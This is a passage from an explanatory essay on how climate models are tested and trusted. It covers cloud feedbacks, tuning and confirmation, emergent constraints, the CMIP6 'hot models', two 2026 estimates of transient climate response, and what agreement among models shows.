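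The IPCC estimates that the net feedback will then be weaker than the historical one by 0.5 ± 0.5 W/m² per degree. If it ends up at −1.16, the sum of the values in the table, the historical value would have been −1.66, and a projection from that value would have given only 2.4°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The mechanism does not establish when the change will come, and the IPCC has low confidence that it will come this century. Most models also failed to reproduce the observed pattern of warming in the Pacific.

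The effects this chain leaves out are harder to judge. Climate sensitivity excludes changes in the ice sheets by definition. Over several centuries, their meltwater will probably reduce surface warming somewhat, while over thousands of years the loss of reflective ice very likely adds to it. The IPCC could not quantify either effect. The calculation also takes the carbon dioxide concentration as given, so it does not count any carbon that warming releases from soils. Some theoretical studies suggest that feedbacks could change abruptly within a narrow range of temperatures. The IPCC has low confidence that such global thresholds exist, and about where they would lie, but it has not ruled them out.

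The doctors who prescribed flecainide had no general way to work out how large an unknown effect of the drug might be. Climate scientists are somewhat better placed, because energy is conserved. An omitted process can change the planet's long-term temperature only by changing how much energy the planet absorbs or emits, so scientists can ask how many watts it would contribute. If the process has a large effect and is already under way, satellites have a good chance of detecting it. These checks don't protect against a process that nobody has thought of and that starts only in a warmer world.

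The final condition, being able to calculate the combined effect, is easy to meet for the global average, because the terms can be added. Adding them assumes that they are independent, apart from water vapour and lapse rate. In the models, the terms partly compensate for one another, so assuming independence makes the spread in the net feedback 17% too wide.

### How far sound laws make a sound model

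In 2007, the IPCC's *How Reliable Are the Models Used to Make Projections of Future Climate* gave two reasons for confidence in climate models: they are based on accepted physical principles, and they can reproduce the present climate and past changes. The first is weaker than it sounds, because a model can obey every conservation law and still simulate clouds in the wrong places.

The physicist Freeman Dyson pressed this point, calling models "full of fudge factors that are fitted to the existing climate" (quoted in Science of Doom's *Opinions and Perspectives*, 2019). He saw no reason why those factors should work in a world with more carbon dioxide. The IPCC conceded part of this in 2007, when it traced most model errors to small-scale processes, notably in clouds, that models can only approximate.

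Clouds over the Southern Ocean show how such an error can distort a projection. Many of these clouds contain both ice and water droplets that stay liquid below 0°C. Warming turns some of the ice into droplets, which are smaller and far more numerous, so the clouds become brighter and reflect more sunlight. Many models in CMIP's fifth round had too little liquid in these clouds, and therefore too much ice to convert. The IPCC explains that they exaggerated the brightening, a feedback that limits warming. Some models in the sixth round have more realistic clouds and a weaker limiting effect. Although the laws of physics were the same in both rounds, the average cloud feedback across all the models rose by about 20% from the fifth to the sixth, which was the main reason the sixth-round models had higher climate sensitivity.

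Dyson was right that formulas fitted to the present can mislead, but his objection applies most to clouds and hardly at all to the calculation up to 2.0°C, which makes little use of such formulas. Someone who rejected every estimate of the cloud feedback would have to accept a much wider range of possible warming, but would have no particular reason to expect a low value, since the cloud formulas could just as well be underestimating the warming.

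In *Climate Models*, the philosophers Martin Carrier and Johannes Lenhard (2019) offer a more careful version of the argument from physics, with three standards for judging whether a model is reliable. The first is striking confirmation, meaning success with a result that would have been surprising if the model were wrong. The second is support from causal arguments independent of the model. The third is agreement among models that share a causal core, the part that explains their results, but differ elsewhere. Such agreement supports the core. By these standards, Carrier and Lenhard consider climate models reliable for some broad features and long-term tendencies of the climate, and for the size of some smaller-scale mechanisms. They are less convinced that models are adequate for estimating probabilities, especially those of rare events.

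The standard of independent causal arguments is the most useful one here because it requires both sound equations inside the model and a reason to expect the result without running the model. The derivation of greenhouse warming largely provides such a reason. A hand calculation gives a Planck response of about 3.3 without any climate model, and satellites give a water vapour feedback close to the simulated one. Later steps in the derivation rely more on models. For clouds, the IPCC used observations and theory wherever it could but still needed models to turn them into a global figure.

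Lenhard had earlier been more pessimistic about complex models. In 2010, he and the philosopher Eric Winsberg argued that nobody can tell which part of such a model caused a given error. If that were generally true, knowing the physics of the parts would do little to help scientists judge the whole. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists often do trace errors, by comparing a model's output with what they know about how its components behave. The work on Southern Ocean clouds seems to be an example. It does not show that every error is traceable, and the IPCC reports that models still share errors in subtropical low clouds and tropical anvil clouds, two of the kinds that matter most for the feedback.

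### Why regional rainfall is harder

The argument works best for global temperature because the heat that winds and ocean currents move from one region to another cancels out in the planet's energy budget. These transfers are enormous, so a forecaster predicting the temperature of a single region also has to calculate how the winds and currents will change.

Some regional patterns still have a fairly simple explanation. The Arctic warms more than the global average because several processes add to its warming, including the loss of ice and more moisture arriving from the south. Their combined effect is less certain, and projections of Arctic warming this century range from two to four times the global average. Land warms about 50% more than ocean according to Hargreaves and Annan, partly because drier ground has less water to cool it by evaporation.

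Water and energy budgets also limit total rainfall. Over time, as much water must fall as evaporates, and the atmosphere has to radiate away the heat that condensation releases. Global rainfall therefore grows by only a few per cent per degree of warming, while water vapour grows by 7%. But no such budget determines where the rain will fall. If a rain belt moves 200 kilometres north, a valley on its southern edge may lose much of its water while the global total hardly changes. A shift of that size spans only one or two grid cells in a typical model and depends on winds, mountains, storms and a parameterisation of convection.

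The change in rainfall in one place is often a small difference between large opposing effects, such as moister air and fewer storms, so a modest error in either can make a model project less rain instead of more. Hargreaves and Annan report that even the sign of the change is uncertain in many areas over the coming decades. Modelling groups hope to improve these projections by using grid cells only a few kilometres across. Schmidt explains that at this scale a model can calculate convection from the laws of physics instead of using a fitted formula, though it will still need approximations for cloud droplets and ice crystals.

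## What past observations show about a model's future performance

Modelling groups usually support their projections by comparing the past climate that their model simulates with the one that people observed. Written out, the argument is:

1. The model reproduces the climate of the past century.
2. A model that reproduces the climate of the past century is adequate for projecting the climate of the next.
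3. The model is therefore adequate for projecting the climate of the next century.

Anyone with the data can check whether a model fits past observations. Trusting its projections on that basis also requires assuming that a good fit to the past makes them more reliable, and modellers rarely state this assumption. Christoph Baumberger, Reto Knutti and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn point out in *Building confidence in climate model projections* (2017) that the usual scores for how well a model fits observations don't show what a given score implies for its projections.

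Two climate models can match past warming equally well and still project different futures if they differ in how strongly aerosols cool the planet. These fine particles, many of them from burning coal and oil, cool it by reflecting sunlight and changing clouds. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of this cooling from 0.6 to 1.6 W/m². Suppose that greenhouse gases have so far added 3.5 W/m², that the planet has warmed by 1.2°C, and that warming is proportional to net forcing. A model with the weakest aerosol cooling then has a net forcing of 2.9 W/m² and must warm by 0.41°C per W/m² to match the record. A model with the strongest has a net forcing of 1.9 W/m² and must warm by 0.63°C per W/m². Both reproduce the 1.2°C exactly, so the global temperature record can't be used to choose between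 them. But if the air later becomes clean while greenhouse gas forcing rises to 6 W/m², the first model projects 2.5°C of warming and the second 3.8°C.

Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn still count fit with past observations as a reason for confidence. They want modellers to combine it with agreement among models and support from background knowledge, and to explain that support explicitly. Background knowledge includes the physics behind the equations and whatever scientists know about the processes that matter for the projection. In the aerosol example, independent measurements of how particles affect clouds could provide a reason to prefer one model when the temperature record does not. Together, these considerations form an argument that a model is adequate, but they do not guarantee it, and further evidence can strengthen or weaken the argument.

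### Adequate for what

Every climate model has known errors, so it makes little sense to ask whether observations confirm the model as a whole. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), Wendy Parker proposed testing the narrower hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as projecting global temperature for the 2090s to within half a degree under a given emissions path.

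Parker's *Climate Science* argues, in the case of data sets, against the view that a closer likeness is a better model. Its example is a table of global temperature for each year since 1880. The uncertainty ranges of many years overlap, so nobody can use the table to rank all the years by temperature. But the ranges for 2000 and 2015 are far apart, so the table may well be good enough to show that 2015 was hotter, provided that its makers dealt properly with the main sources of error. The table doesn't have to be perfectly accurate for that. For some purposes even perfect accuracy may not be enough, because a reader who wants to see the trend is better served by a graph than by a long list of exact numbers.

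An energy-balance climate model has no rain, winds or continents, yet it may be adequate for projecting global temperature, while a detailed simulation with realistic storms may be inadequate if its clouds respond wrongly to warming. A score that averages a model's errors over dozens of variables combines errors that matter for the projection with errors that don't.

Parker's proposal makes evaluation more relevant but also harder. To test whether a model is adequate for projecting global temperature, scientists must know what such a model should get right about the present. A poor simulation of the Indian monsoon might not matter, but it would matter a great deal if it came from a fault in the convection formula that distorts tropical clouds everywhere. Scientists need some understanding of how the processes in the model connect to decide which observations are relevant, so even judging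 a model's record depends partly on knowledge of mechanism.

### Whether data used for tuning can also confirm

If modellers have tuned a model to match an observation, the match seems to show only that they tuned it competently. Many climate scientists therefore want to use separate data for tuning and testing. The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl disagreed in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013). In their Bayesian argument, evidence supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that the evidence was more probable under the first.

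Suppose two climate models, A and B, represent clouds by different formulas. Each formula has one number that theory does not fix, with ten equally plausible values. A reproduces the temperature record with six of its values, and B with only one. After tuning, both models match the record equally well. But the record had a probability of 6 in 10 under A's formula and 1 in 10 under B's, so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by six. Using the same record to choose the values is also legitimate, and the calculation already penalises a formula flexible enough to match almost any record, because few of its settings would have matched this one.

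This comparison is hard to make in practice because modellers must know how many plausible settings would have failed. They rarely have that count, since full simulations are too slow for them to try every setting. Even a sixfold advantage over B would not show that A is adequate for 2100, because both formulas might fail in a warmer world. Steele and Werndl accept that strong claims of confirmation may often be unjustified, but they deny that the double use of data is the reason.

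The philosopher Mathias Frisch replied in *Predictivism and old evidence* (2015) that a successful prediction can confirm a model more than a match achieved by tuning. Frisch does not hold that data used for tuning are worthless as evidence, so the dispute is narrower than it appears. The aerosol example suggests why prediction might count for more. A group can reach the right warming by letting an error in clouds cancel an error in aerosols, but the errors usually won't cancel in data that weren't used for tuning.

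Modelling groups tune most of the latest generation of climate models, directly or indirectly, to observed temperature and to the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the energy absorbed from the sun minus the energy radiated to space. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, know of no systematic tuning to the separate trends in sunlight and infrared radiation. The models agree fairly well on temperature and the net imbalance but differ widely on how much each kind of radiation contributes to that imbalance. Gyuleva and colleagues conclude that an observation can no longer distinguish good models from bad ones once modellers have tuned to it. Steele and Werndl could accept this, since an observation that every tuned model matches cannot distinguish between them, whatever it showed about the models'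 structures beforehand.

In *Should We Assess Climate Model Predictions in Light of Severe Tests?* (2011), the philosopher Joel Katzav asked for more than unused data. He drew on Karl Popper's idea that a test is severe if the theory is likely to fail it, judging by everything else scientists know. Popper's example was general relativity's prediction that the sun would bend starlight by a particular amount, which astronomers checked during the eclipse of 1919. The cooling of the stratosphere, which Manabe and Wetherald's model predicted in 1967, is a somewhat similar case, because the stratosphere should have warmed if a brighter sun were causing global warming.

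Under the philosopher Deborah Mayo's related standard, data support a claim only if they come from a severe test, meaning one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Parker argues that the evidence for warming since the late nineteenth century meets this demanding standard. Projections are harder to support in this way. A fault in a cloud formula that affects results only in a much warmer world would not make the model fail any test against the past century, so no such test is severe with respect to that fault. Passing severe tests can rule out many ways of being wrong, but identifying those that remain again requires reasoning about mechanism.

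### Emergent constraints

Climate scientists cannot yet observe a model's errors in 2100, so they look for a quantity they can observe today that correlates with the future change they want to estimate. This correlation, which appears only when they compare many models, is the basis of an emergent constraint. Observing the present quantity in the real world then narrows the estimate of the future change. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020) review this method in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*.

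The best-established example, published by Alex Hall and Xin Qu in 2006, concerns the feedback from melting snow, whose strength under climate change differs almost threefold between models. The same feedback operates every spring as the northern snow retreats. Hall and Qu found that models with a stronger feedback in spring also have a stronger one under climate change, and that the relation is nearly linear. Satellites can measure the spring feedback, and a model that underestimates it today will probably underestimate the future feedback too.

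The calculation is an ordinary regression. If *X* is the observable quantity and *Y* the future one, researchers fit a line across the models:

*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *ε*

Here *a* and *b* are the intercept and slope, and *ε* is the distance of each model from the line. Putting the observed value *X*obs into the equation gives a best estimate of *a* + *bX*obs. With *N* models, its variance is approximately:

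*s*²[1 + 1/*N* + (*X*obs − *X̄*)²/(*N*σ*ₓ*²)] + *b*²σobs²

Here *s*² is the variance of the models around the line, *X̄* and σ*ₓ*² are the mean and variance of *X* across the models, and σobs² is the variance of the error in the observation. The estimate is therefore poor if the models scatter widely around the line, if the real world lies near the edge of the models' range, or if the observation is uncertain and the line is steep. The formula also assumes that the real climate belongs to the same population as the models. If it does not, the error can be much larger than the formula gives, and more data will not reveal it.

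Many recent constraints use past warming to estimate the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. It is lower than equilibrium climate sensitivity because the deep ocean is still absorbing heat. In simple energy-balance models, warming is roughly proportional to forcing, so the transient response should equal the observed warming times the ratio of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide to the forcing over the observed period. With round numbers, 0.9°C of warming from 2 W/m² would give 0.9 × 3.93/2, or about 1.8°C. Researchers usually start the observed period in the 1970s or 1980s because greenhouse gases have dominated the change in forcing since then, so an error in aerosols can cancel less of an error in sensitivity.

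### How a constraint can mislead

Some relations arise by chance. A researcher who tries a hundred observables with no real connection to future warming should expect about five to pass the usual 5% significance test. With 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.36 is enough to pass. But models share code and formulas, and if 30 of them carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the threshold should be 0.63. Williamson and colleagues therefore want constraints to rest on physical principles and warn against searching model output for correlations. Physical arguments can still be disputed. In 2018, Peter Cox and colleagues used a simple energy-balance model to derive a relation between year-to-year temperature variability and climate sensitivity, and several groups contested the result.

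A constraint can also fail because the models share an error. If every model omits a process, the fitted line describes the models correctly, but the Earth may lie far from it. This may have happened in the Pacific, where most models did not reproduce the warming pattern of recent decades. Kyle Armour and colleagues argued in 2024 that this pattern had slowed global warming, and that constraints based on past warming were therefore too low. Gyuleva and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints are largely invalid if the models' failure to produce the pattern is a shared fault.

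A new generation of models provides a test of whether a relation was real. In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (2020), Manuel Schlund and colleagues applied eleven published constraints on climate sensitivity, most of them from the fifth round of CMIP or earlier, to models from the sixth. Most of the relations were weaker in the newer models. Hall and Qu's snow relation, by contrast, held in three successive generations.

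The difference makes sense given what each constraint connects. The snow constraint links a process to the same process under other conditions, and that process can be observed every spring. Climate sensitivity is the combined result of all the feedbacks, so an observable tied to one kind of cloud will stop predicting it once modellers change how they represent another kind. Similarly, in Steel's example of rats and mice, comparing one stage of a mechanism was useful only if the researchers knew that the outcome depended mainly on that stage.

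Scientists can rarely compare a constraint with what happened later. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen did so in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, relating the models' average energy imbalance in 2001–2012 to the warming between that period and 2013–2024. The line fitted to all the simulations passed through the observed values, so the constraint would have predicted the warming correctly. But of the simulations whose imbalance agreed with the observed one, one cooled and another warmed more than twice as fast as the real world. When Bimpiri and colleagues fitted separate lines to many runs of the same model, the slopes were about the same as the slope across all models. They infer that the skill came mostly from natural variability, because a run that happens to be cool early on has a larger imbalance and catches up later. The correct prediction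 is therefore weak evidence about which model has the right physics, although a researcher who saw only the line across all models might easily have thought it was strong evidence.

### The hot models

These questions became a practical problem in CMIP's sixth round. The transient response ranged from about 1.3 to 3°C across models, a wider spread than in the previous round, and many models exceeded 2.4°C, the top of the IPCC's very likely range. Boardman and colleagues note that several of the most sensitive models project more than 3°C of warming since pre-industrial times by mid-century, even on an intermediate emissions path.

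The American model CESM2 was among the best at reproducing the general features of today's climate, but its climate sensitivity was above 5°C, and it made the last ice age far too cold. In some of the other new models, the improved Southern Ocean clouds had themselves raised the sensitivity. A possible explanation is that the older models had compensating errors. Correcting only one of these errors can make a projection worse, even if the model then matches today's climate better.

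Tests designed for the specific purpose ranked the models differently from the overall scores. In 2020, Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues, and separately Femke Nijsse and colleagues, compared simulated with observed warming in recent decades. Most models with a high transient response had warmed too fast. The two groups' best estimates of the transient response were 1.6 and 1.7°C, and Tokarska's constrained projections were closer to the middle of the projections from CMIP's fifth round than to the middle of those from its sixth.

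Before its 2021 report, the IPCC usually gave each model the same weight in its headline projections, a practice Knutti called "model democracy". In that report, the panel instead projected global temperature by combining the simulations with observed warming and its own assessment of climate sensitivity. Parker sees the newer ways of weighting projections as consistent with judging models by their fitness for a purpose.

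Stainforth and colleagues had warned in 2007 against weighting complex models by their past performance. They made a partial exception for only one variable, global temperature, so the IPCC's change departs less from their advice than it might seem. The panel could also keep using the hot models for other purposes, because it often described regional changes at a given level of global warming, such as 2 or 3°C, instead of at a given date. A model that reaches 3°C decades too early may still simulate reasonably well where rain falls at that level of warming.

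### A test that low-sensitivity models fail

The tests of 2020 counted mainly against models with high sensitivity, but a test in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) counts against models with low sensitivity. It compares satellite measurements from 2001 to 2023 with 37 models from CMIP's sixth round.

The trend in the total energy imbalance has no clear relation to a model's climate sensitivity, because warming has two opposing effects on the imbalance. A warmer surface emits more infrared radiation, which reduces the imbalance, but the planet also absorbs more sunlight as snow, ice and (in many models) clouds shrink, which increases it. A model that warms a lot can therefore have the same total trend as one that warms little, even though both of its component trends are larger.

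Separating the two kinds of radiation removes this ambiguity. All models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C had weak trends in both, while the satellites recorded strong ones. In a statistical comparison that allowed for natural variability, every model with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or less fell outside the observed range. The models with a sensitivity of 4°C or more were scattered widely, so the test does little to distinguish a sensitivity of 4°C from one of 5°C.

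Myhre and colleagues also considered two other reasons why the low-sensitivity models might not match the satellite data. The first is that the models simulate the atmosphere correctly but have the wrong pattern of sea surface temperature. Supplying the observed pattern to the atmospheric part of one such model, NorESM2, strengthened its trends but left them well short of the satellite values. The second is that aerosol pollution has fallen faster than the models assume, which would let in more sunlight without any feedback. For a model with a sensitivity of 2.5°C to match the observed trend in sunlight, the models' aerosol trend would have to be too small by at least half, which Myhre and colleagues consider unlikely. The argument is fairly strong because it uses a quantity that modellers did not tune to and gives a physical reason for the relation, but it depends on a single satellite record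 of a little over two decades.

### Why two estimates from 2026 differ

Two groups updated the constraints on the transient response in 2026. Boardman and colleagues found 1.81°C, almost the same as the IPCC's best estimate, and concluded that the record heat of 2023 and 2024 gave no reason to raise it. Their projections lie in the low to middle part of the CMIP6 range. Gyuleva and colleagues proposed a range of 1.9 to 2.6°C and argued that earlier constraints had been too low.

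Boardman and colleagues took one run from each of 31 models and used the rate of warming between the averages for 1975–1985 and 2014–2024 as their observable. Averaging over eleven years removes most of the effect of a single El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for a year or so, but it does not remove longer natural swings. When the group assumed it had underestimated such variability by a factor of 2.7, the worst case among the models, the range widened only from 1.28–2.33°C to 1.18–2.42°C. This test treats slow variability as noise that could have gone either way, so it cannot show whether variability actually pushed the observed trend down.

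Gyuleva and colleagues tried to estimate how much natural variability had affected the observed trend. They used climate models with at least five runs each. Runs of the same model under the same forcing differ only through natural variability, so subtracting the average of all the runs from one run gives variability's contribution in each year. They trained a regression to estimate that contribution from maps of surface temperature, applied it to the observed maps, and subtracted the result from the observed trend. For 1981–2014, a period that includes the slow warming of the 2000s, the correction raised the trend by 0.026°C per decade and the estimated transient response by 0.21°C. Together with the data from 2015 to 2024, this implies that estimates from trends ending in 2014 were too low by about 0.3°C.

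The correction is much smaller when the trend runs to 2024, however, because the later years were warm. The table compares the results.

| Evidence | Best estimate of transient response (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment, 2021 | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Boardman: warming 1975–2024 | 1.81 | 1.28 to 2.33 |
| Gyuleva: warming 1981–2024, uncorrected | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| Gyuleva: warming 1981–2024, corrected for variability | 1.8 | upper end 2.3 |
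| Gyuleva: warming 2001–2024, corrected for variability | 2.0 | upper end 2.6 |
| Gyuleva: trends in sunlight and infrared 2001–2024, uncorrected | 2.4 | 1.8 to 3.0 |

The two groups' estimates agree almost exactly when based on long-term warming alone, with or without the correction for variability. Their final estimates differ because Gyuleva and colleagues add the two radiation trends that Myhre's group had used and give weight to the period since 2001. Gyuleva and colleagues' final range is the overlap between the estimates from radiation and from temperature. Its lower limit of 1.9°C comes from the radiation trends, and its upper limit of 2.6°C comes from warming since 2001.

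This range calls for caution because the overlap of two 90% ranges is not itself a 90% range. The overlap also narrows as the two estimates diverge, so conflicting evidence can look like precision. The conflict here is considerable. For the long period, no model reproduced both the observed warming and radiation trends, even allowing for variability, and for the period since 2001 only one family of models did. This suggests either that the models share an error in how they link temperature to radiation or that the climate's response has changed in recent decades. Gyuleva and colleagues found some evidence for both. They could not rule out natural variability as the reason the period since 2001 gives a higher estimate than the longer one, and in their conference summary they describe constraints from short, recent trends as much more uncertain.

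News coverage used the 25% figure. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) gives the group's best estimate as 2.25°C, which is the middle of its range and 25% above the IPCC's 1.8°C. According to Anadolu Agency's *World could warm 3.25C by 2100 under current policies, Swiss-German study suggests* (2026), Gyuleva expects 25% more warming on any emissions path without immediate and drastic cuts. Gyuleva added that the results change only how soon or how likely a 3°C world is, not what it would be like.

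The headline's 3.25°C is 25% higher than 2.6°C, a widely used projection for current policies. If the figure was calculated by scaling up that projection, the calculation is probably too simple. The planet has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, and a new estimate of climate sensitivity cannot change that. The extra 0.65°C would all have to come from future warming, which would rise from 1.2 to 1.85°C, an increase of more than half.

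Other scientists Aris quotes were mostly favourable. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the filtering of natural variability but was not yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good measure of a model's performance. The two groups differ mainly on this point, and Bimpiri and colleagues give his doubt some support. They found that the average energy imbalance since 2001, as opposed to its trend, is closely related to climate sensitivity and favours models with sensitivities between 3 and 5°C. But most models underestimate how fast the imbalance has grown, and Bimpiri and colleagues think natural variability or errors in the forcing are likelier explanations than sensitivities that are too low. If they are right, part of the trend that raises Gyuleva's estimate has little to do with how the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

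The evidence against a low sensitivity is therefore better than the evidence for a 25% increase. Boardman's range still includes a transient response of 1.3°C, which is hard to reconcile with the radiation measurements. Gyuleva's range excludes the IPCC's best estimate, but it relies on a relation that the models reproduce poorly. *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance*, which combines both kinds of data in another way, also points towards more persistent warming. It finds that the rate at which the Earth gains heat is very unlikely to start falling before the early 2040s, even with low emissions. The unadjusted models project that decline more than ten years earlier.

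More years of temperature data should help settle whether warming has really moved closer to the faster-warming models. Gyuleva and colleagues expect more data to help little with the radiation trends, because most of the uncertainty comes from the scatter of the models around the fitted line, and reducing it requires better models.

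## Agreement among climate models

Climate models that fit the past equally well can project different futures. When they project the same future, many climate scientists take that as a reason to believe it. They argue that modelling groups make different choices about clouds, oceans and grid cells, so a result that all their models share probably doesn't depend on those choices and is probably true. Climate scientists and philosophers call such a result robust. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2014) reports that a survey of six leading climate journals found 118 articles since 1990 that drew confidence from roughly this kind of agreement.

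Woodward distinguished several other meanings of robustness in 2006. Measurement robustness is agreement between different ways of measuring the same quantity. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin used thirteen methods to find Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Such different methods would have been very unlikely to agree on a wrong value. Derivational robustness means that a model still yields a result after one of its assumptions is replaced. Inferential robustness means that the same data lead to the same conclusion under a range of competing assumptions. Woodward held that this confirms the conclusion only if the range is complete and so includes the true assumption, which scientists can almost never guarantee. Climate models are much less independent than Perrin's methods, because many of them are variants of one another.

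### What the IPCC's maps show

On its maps of projected change, the IPCC marks where climate models agree. For its 2021 report, it compared the models from CMIP's sixth round at each point of a grid covering the Earth. It reported a robust signal only where at least 80% of the models agreed on whether the variable would rise or fall and at least 66% projected a change that stood out from natural variability.

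The condition about variability is needed because models can agree by chance. If greenhouse gases had no effect on rainfall somewhere, each simulation would still show a small rise or fall, and at least ten of twelve independent simulations would agree on the sign about 4% of the time. On a map with thousands of points, that would produce many patches of apparent agreement. Disagreement can mislead too, since models may split evenly on the sign because they all project hardly any change. Tebaldi, Arblaster and Knutti pointed out in *Mapping model agreement on future climate projections* (2011) that the criteria behind such maps often ignored natural variability.

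The IPCC does not claim that the results marked as robust are likely to be right, though readers often assume so. Parker's *Climate Science* notes that the panel warned in its 2013 report against basing confidence on agreement alone. Scientists also have to consider how far the models depend on one another, how well they simulated relevant changes in the past, and how well anyone understands the processes behind the projected change. Temperature meets both mapping conditions at many grid points, but rainfall and humidity, about which people would most like reassurance, meet them much less often.

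### Models as voters

Climate scientists call the equal weighting of all models "model democracy" or "one model, one vote". Parker gives several reasons for it. There is no accepted way to measure how much better one leading model is than another at a given projection, and the average of many models often matches past observations better than single models do. Equal weighting also lets the IPCC avoid publicly rating some country's flagship model below others.

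If models are voters, a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet applies to them. Suppose each voter answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *r*, and no voter's error makes another's more likely. If *r* is above one half, the majority is more likely than not to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With twelve voters, the probability that at least seven are right is:

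*P* = Σ C(12, *k*) *r*ᵏ(1 − *r*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to 12

Here C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of twelve. The table gives the result for three cases, counting a tie as a failure. It also shows how often the agreed answer is right when agreement is strong.

| Twelve voters | Majority right | Right when at least ten agree | Right when all twelve agree |
|---|---|---|---|
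| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 88% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Independent, each right 45% of the time | 26% | 16% | 8% |
| Each right 70% of the time, but with a 10% chance of a fault that misleads all of them | 87% | 81% | 31% |

A voter who is right 45% of the time does only slightly worse than chance, but if twelve such voters independently agree, that is strong evidence that their answer is wrong. Adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and with 101 of them it would be right only about 16% of the time.

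In the last case, each voter is right 78% of the time when the common fault is absent and always wrong when it is present, or right 70% of the time overall. The majority does almost as well as it would with independent voters. But twelve voters who are each right 78% of the time rarely all agree, so when they do, the common fault is the more likely explanation. Adding voters cannot raise the majority's success rate above 90%.

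Researchers have estimated how many independent models an ensemble is worth by checking how often its members make the same errors in simulating past climate. Parker cites two such studies from 2011 and concludes that the dozens of models in CMIP may amount to only about a dozen independent ones. If 41 models were independent and each was right 70% of the time, the majority would be right over 99% of the time. With only 12 independent models, the figure would be closer to 88%.

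The evidence on shared errors is mixed. If the models' errors are at least partly independent, the average of many models should be more accurate than the individual ones. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) states that it is, both in seasonal forecasts and in simulations of the present climate. It also says that the models share some systematic errors, and that no ensemble can cover every way of building a model because the groups' resources are limited. A blog post by climate scientists, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), describes a test of the models from CMIP's third round. As far as the researchers could tell, the truth lay towards the centre of the models' spread, so they considered weighting the models equally a reasonable starting point. A large error common to all the models would have pushed the observations to the edge of the spread or beyond it. But the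 test could use only variables already observed, and the post says the result does not show that the projections are good.

A model can also be reliable on one question and unreliable on another. Suppose rainfall in some region will really rise by 12%, and a change counts as significant if it exceeds 10%. The models share a small bias and project 9% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 96% of them will correctly project an increase, but only 42% will correctly project a significant one. Parker makes the general point that when the true change is close to the threshold between two answers, even a small bias shared by many models can make them less likely to be right than a coin toss, and that it is not always easy to tell in advance which questions are like this.

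### A reliability that is hard to establish

Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) examines the conditions under which agreement among models would deserve the trust that people place in it. It concerns what Parker calls interesting hypotheses, which scientists want to investigate further and do not yet consider very likely or very unlikely. Most are about the size of a global or regional change over several decades or longer.

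Agreement among the models in an ensemble would make a hypothesis likely if scientists knew that at least one of the models was adequate for the question, because the answer they all shared would then be right. Scientists could know this if they had built the ensemble to cover the whole range of plausible models, but nobody knows where that range ends, and an ensemble contains whatever models research groups happen to have. A good record on similar questions would also help, but the models have hardly any record on long-term changes.

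Agreement among climate models should at least raise scientists' confidence in a hypothesis if the models are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. Parker held that scientists could not yet show that this condition is met, because the models all leave out some processes and simplify others in similar ways. The jury theorem does not help, since it assumes that the voters, here the models, are right more often than not. Parker called these findings disappointing.

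Parker argued that the value of agreement among models as evidence is mostly unknown, not that agreement counts against a hypothesis. The argument does not weaken the expectation of further warming, which also rests on basic physics, observations and simpler models. But it applies fully to a projection such as a 15% fall in a region's summer rainfall, where scientists may have little to go on except the models.

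### Agreement around a causal core

Lloyd argues that philosophers have focused too much on the models' results and too little on their contents. Climate models that include greenhouse gases all contain some version of the same causal core, the absorption and emission of radiation by those gases. They differ in their formulas for clouds, ocean mixing and other processes. If they all reproduce the observed warming despite these differences, that is a reason to think the core is responsible. The ecologist Richard Levins reasoned in this way about biological models in the 1960s. Lloyd also requires evidence for the assumptions themselves. Laboratory experiments support the core, and field measurements give at least some support to each of the competing cloud formulas.

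Lloyd's main example comes from the IPCC's 2007 report. In 58 simulations with 14 models, human and natural causes together produced roughly the observed twentieth-century warming of about 0.8°C. Another 19 simulations, with five models, included only natural causes such as volcanic eruptions. They also agreed with one another but were too cool. The first set is favoured by its match with observations and the independent evidence for its core. Agreement among its simulations can't favour it, because the second set agreed internally too.

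Climate models have also been tested against a variable that nobody had used to develop them, the height of the tropopause, which is the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere. In 2003 Ben Santer and colleagues found that simulations with human and natural causes closely matched the observed change in this height, while simulations with natural causes alone did not. In *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, Lloyd (2010) uses this result to answer the objection that modellers tuned the simulations to the temperature record.

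Lloyd's account explains well why agreement among climate models supports the claim that greenhouse gases cause warming. It gives much less support to particular numbers. Lloyd presents it mainly as an account of causes and warns that a good explanation may predict poorly. For example, exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles, but only a small share of people exposed fall ill. Models with the same well-tested core still have very different climate sensitivities, mostly because they represent clouds differently. Lloyd accepts that observations can support several incompatible cloud formulas at once, and that small differences between them can change a model's output considerably.

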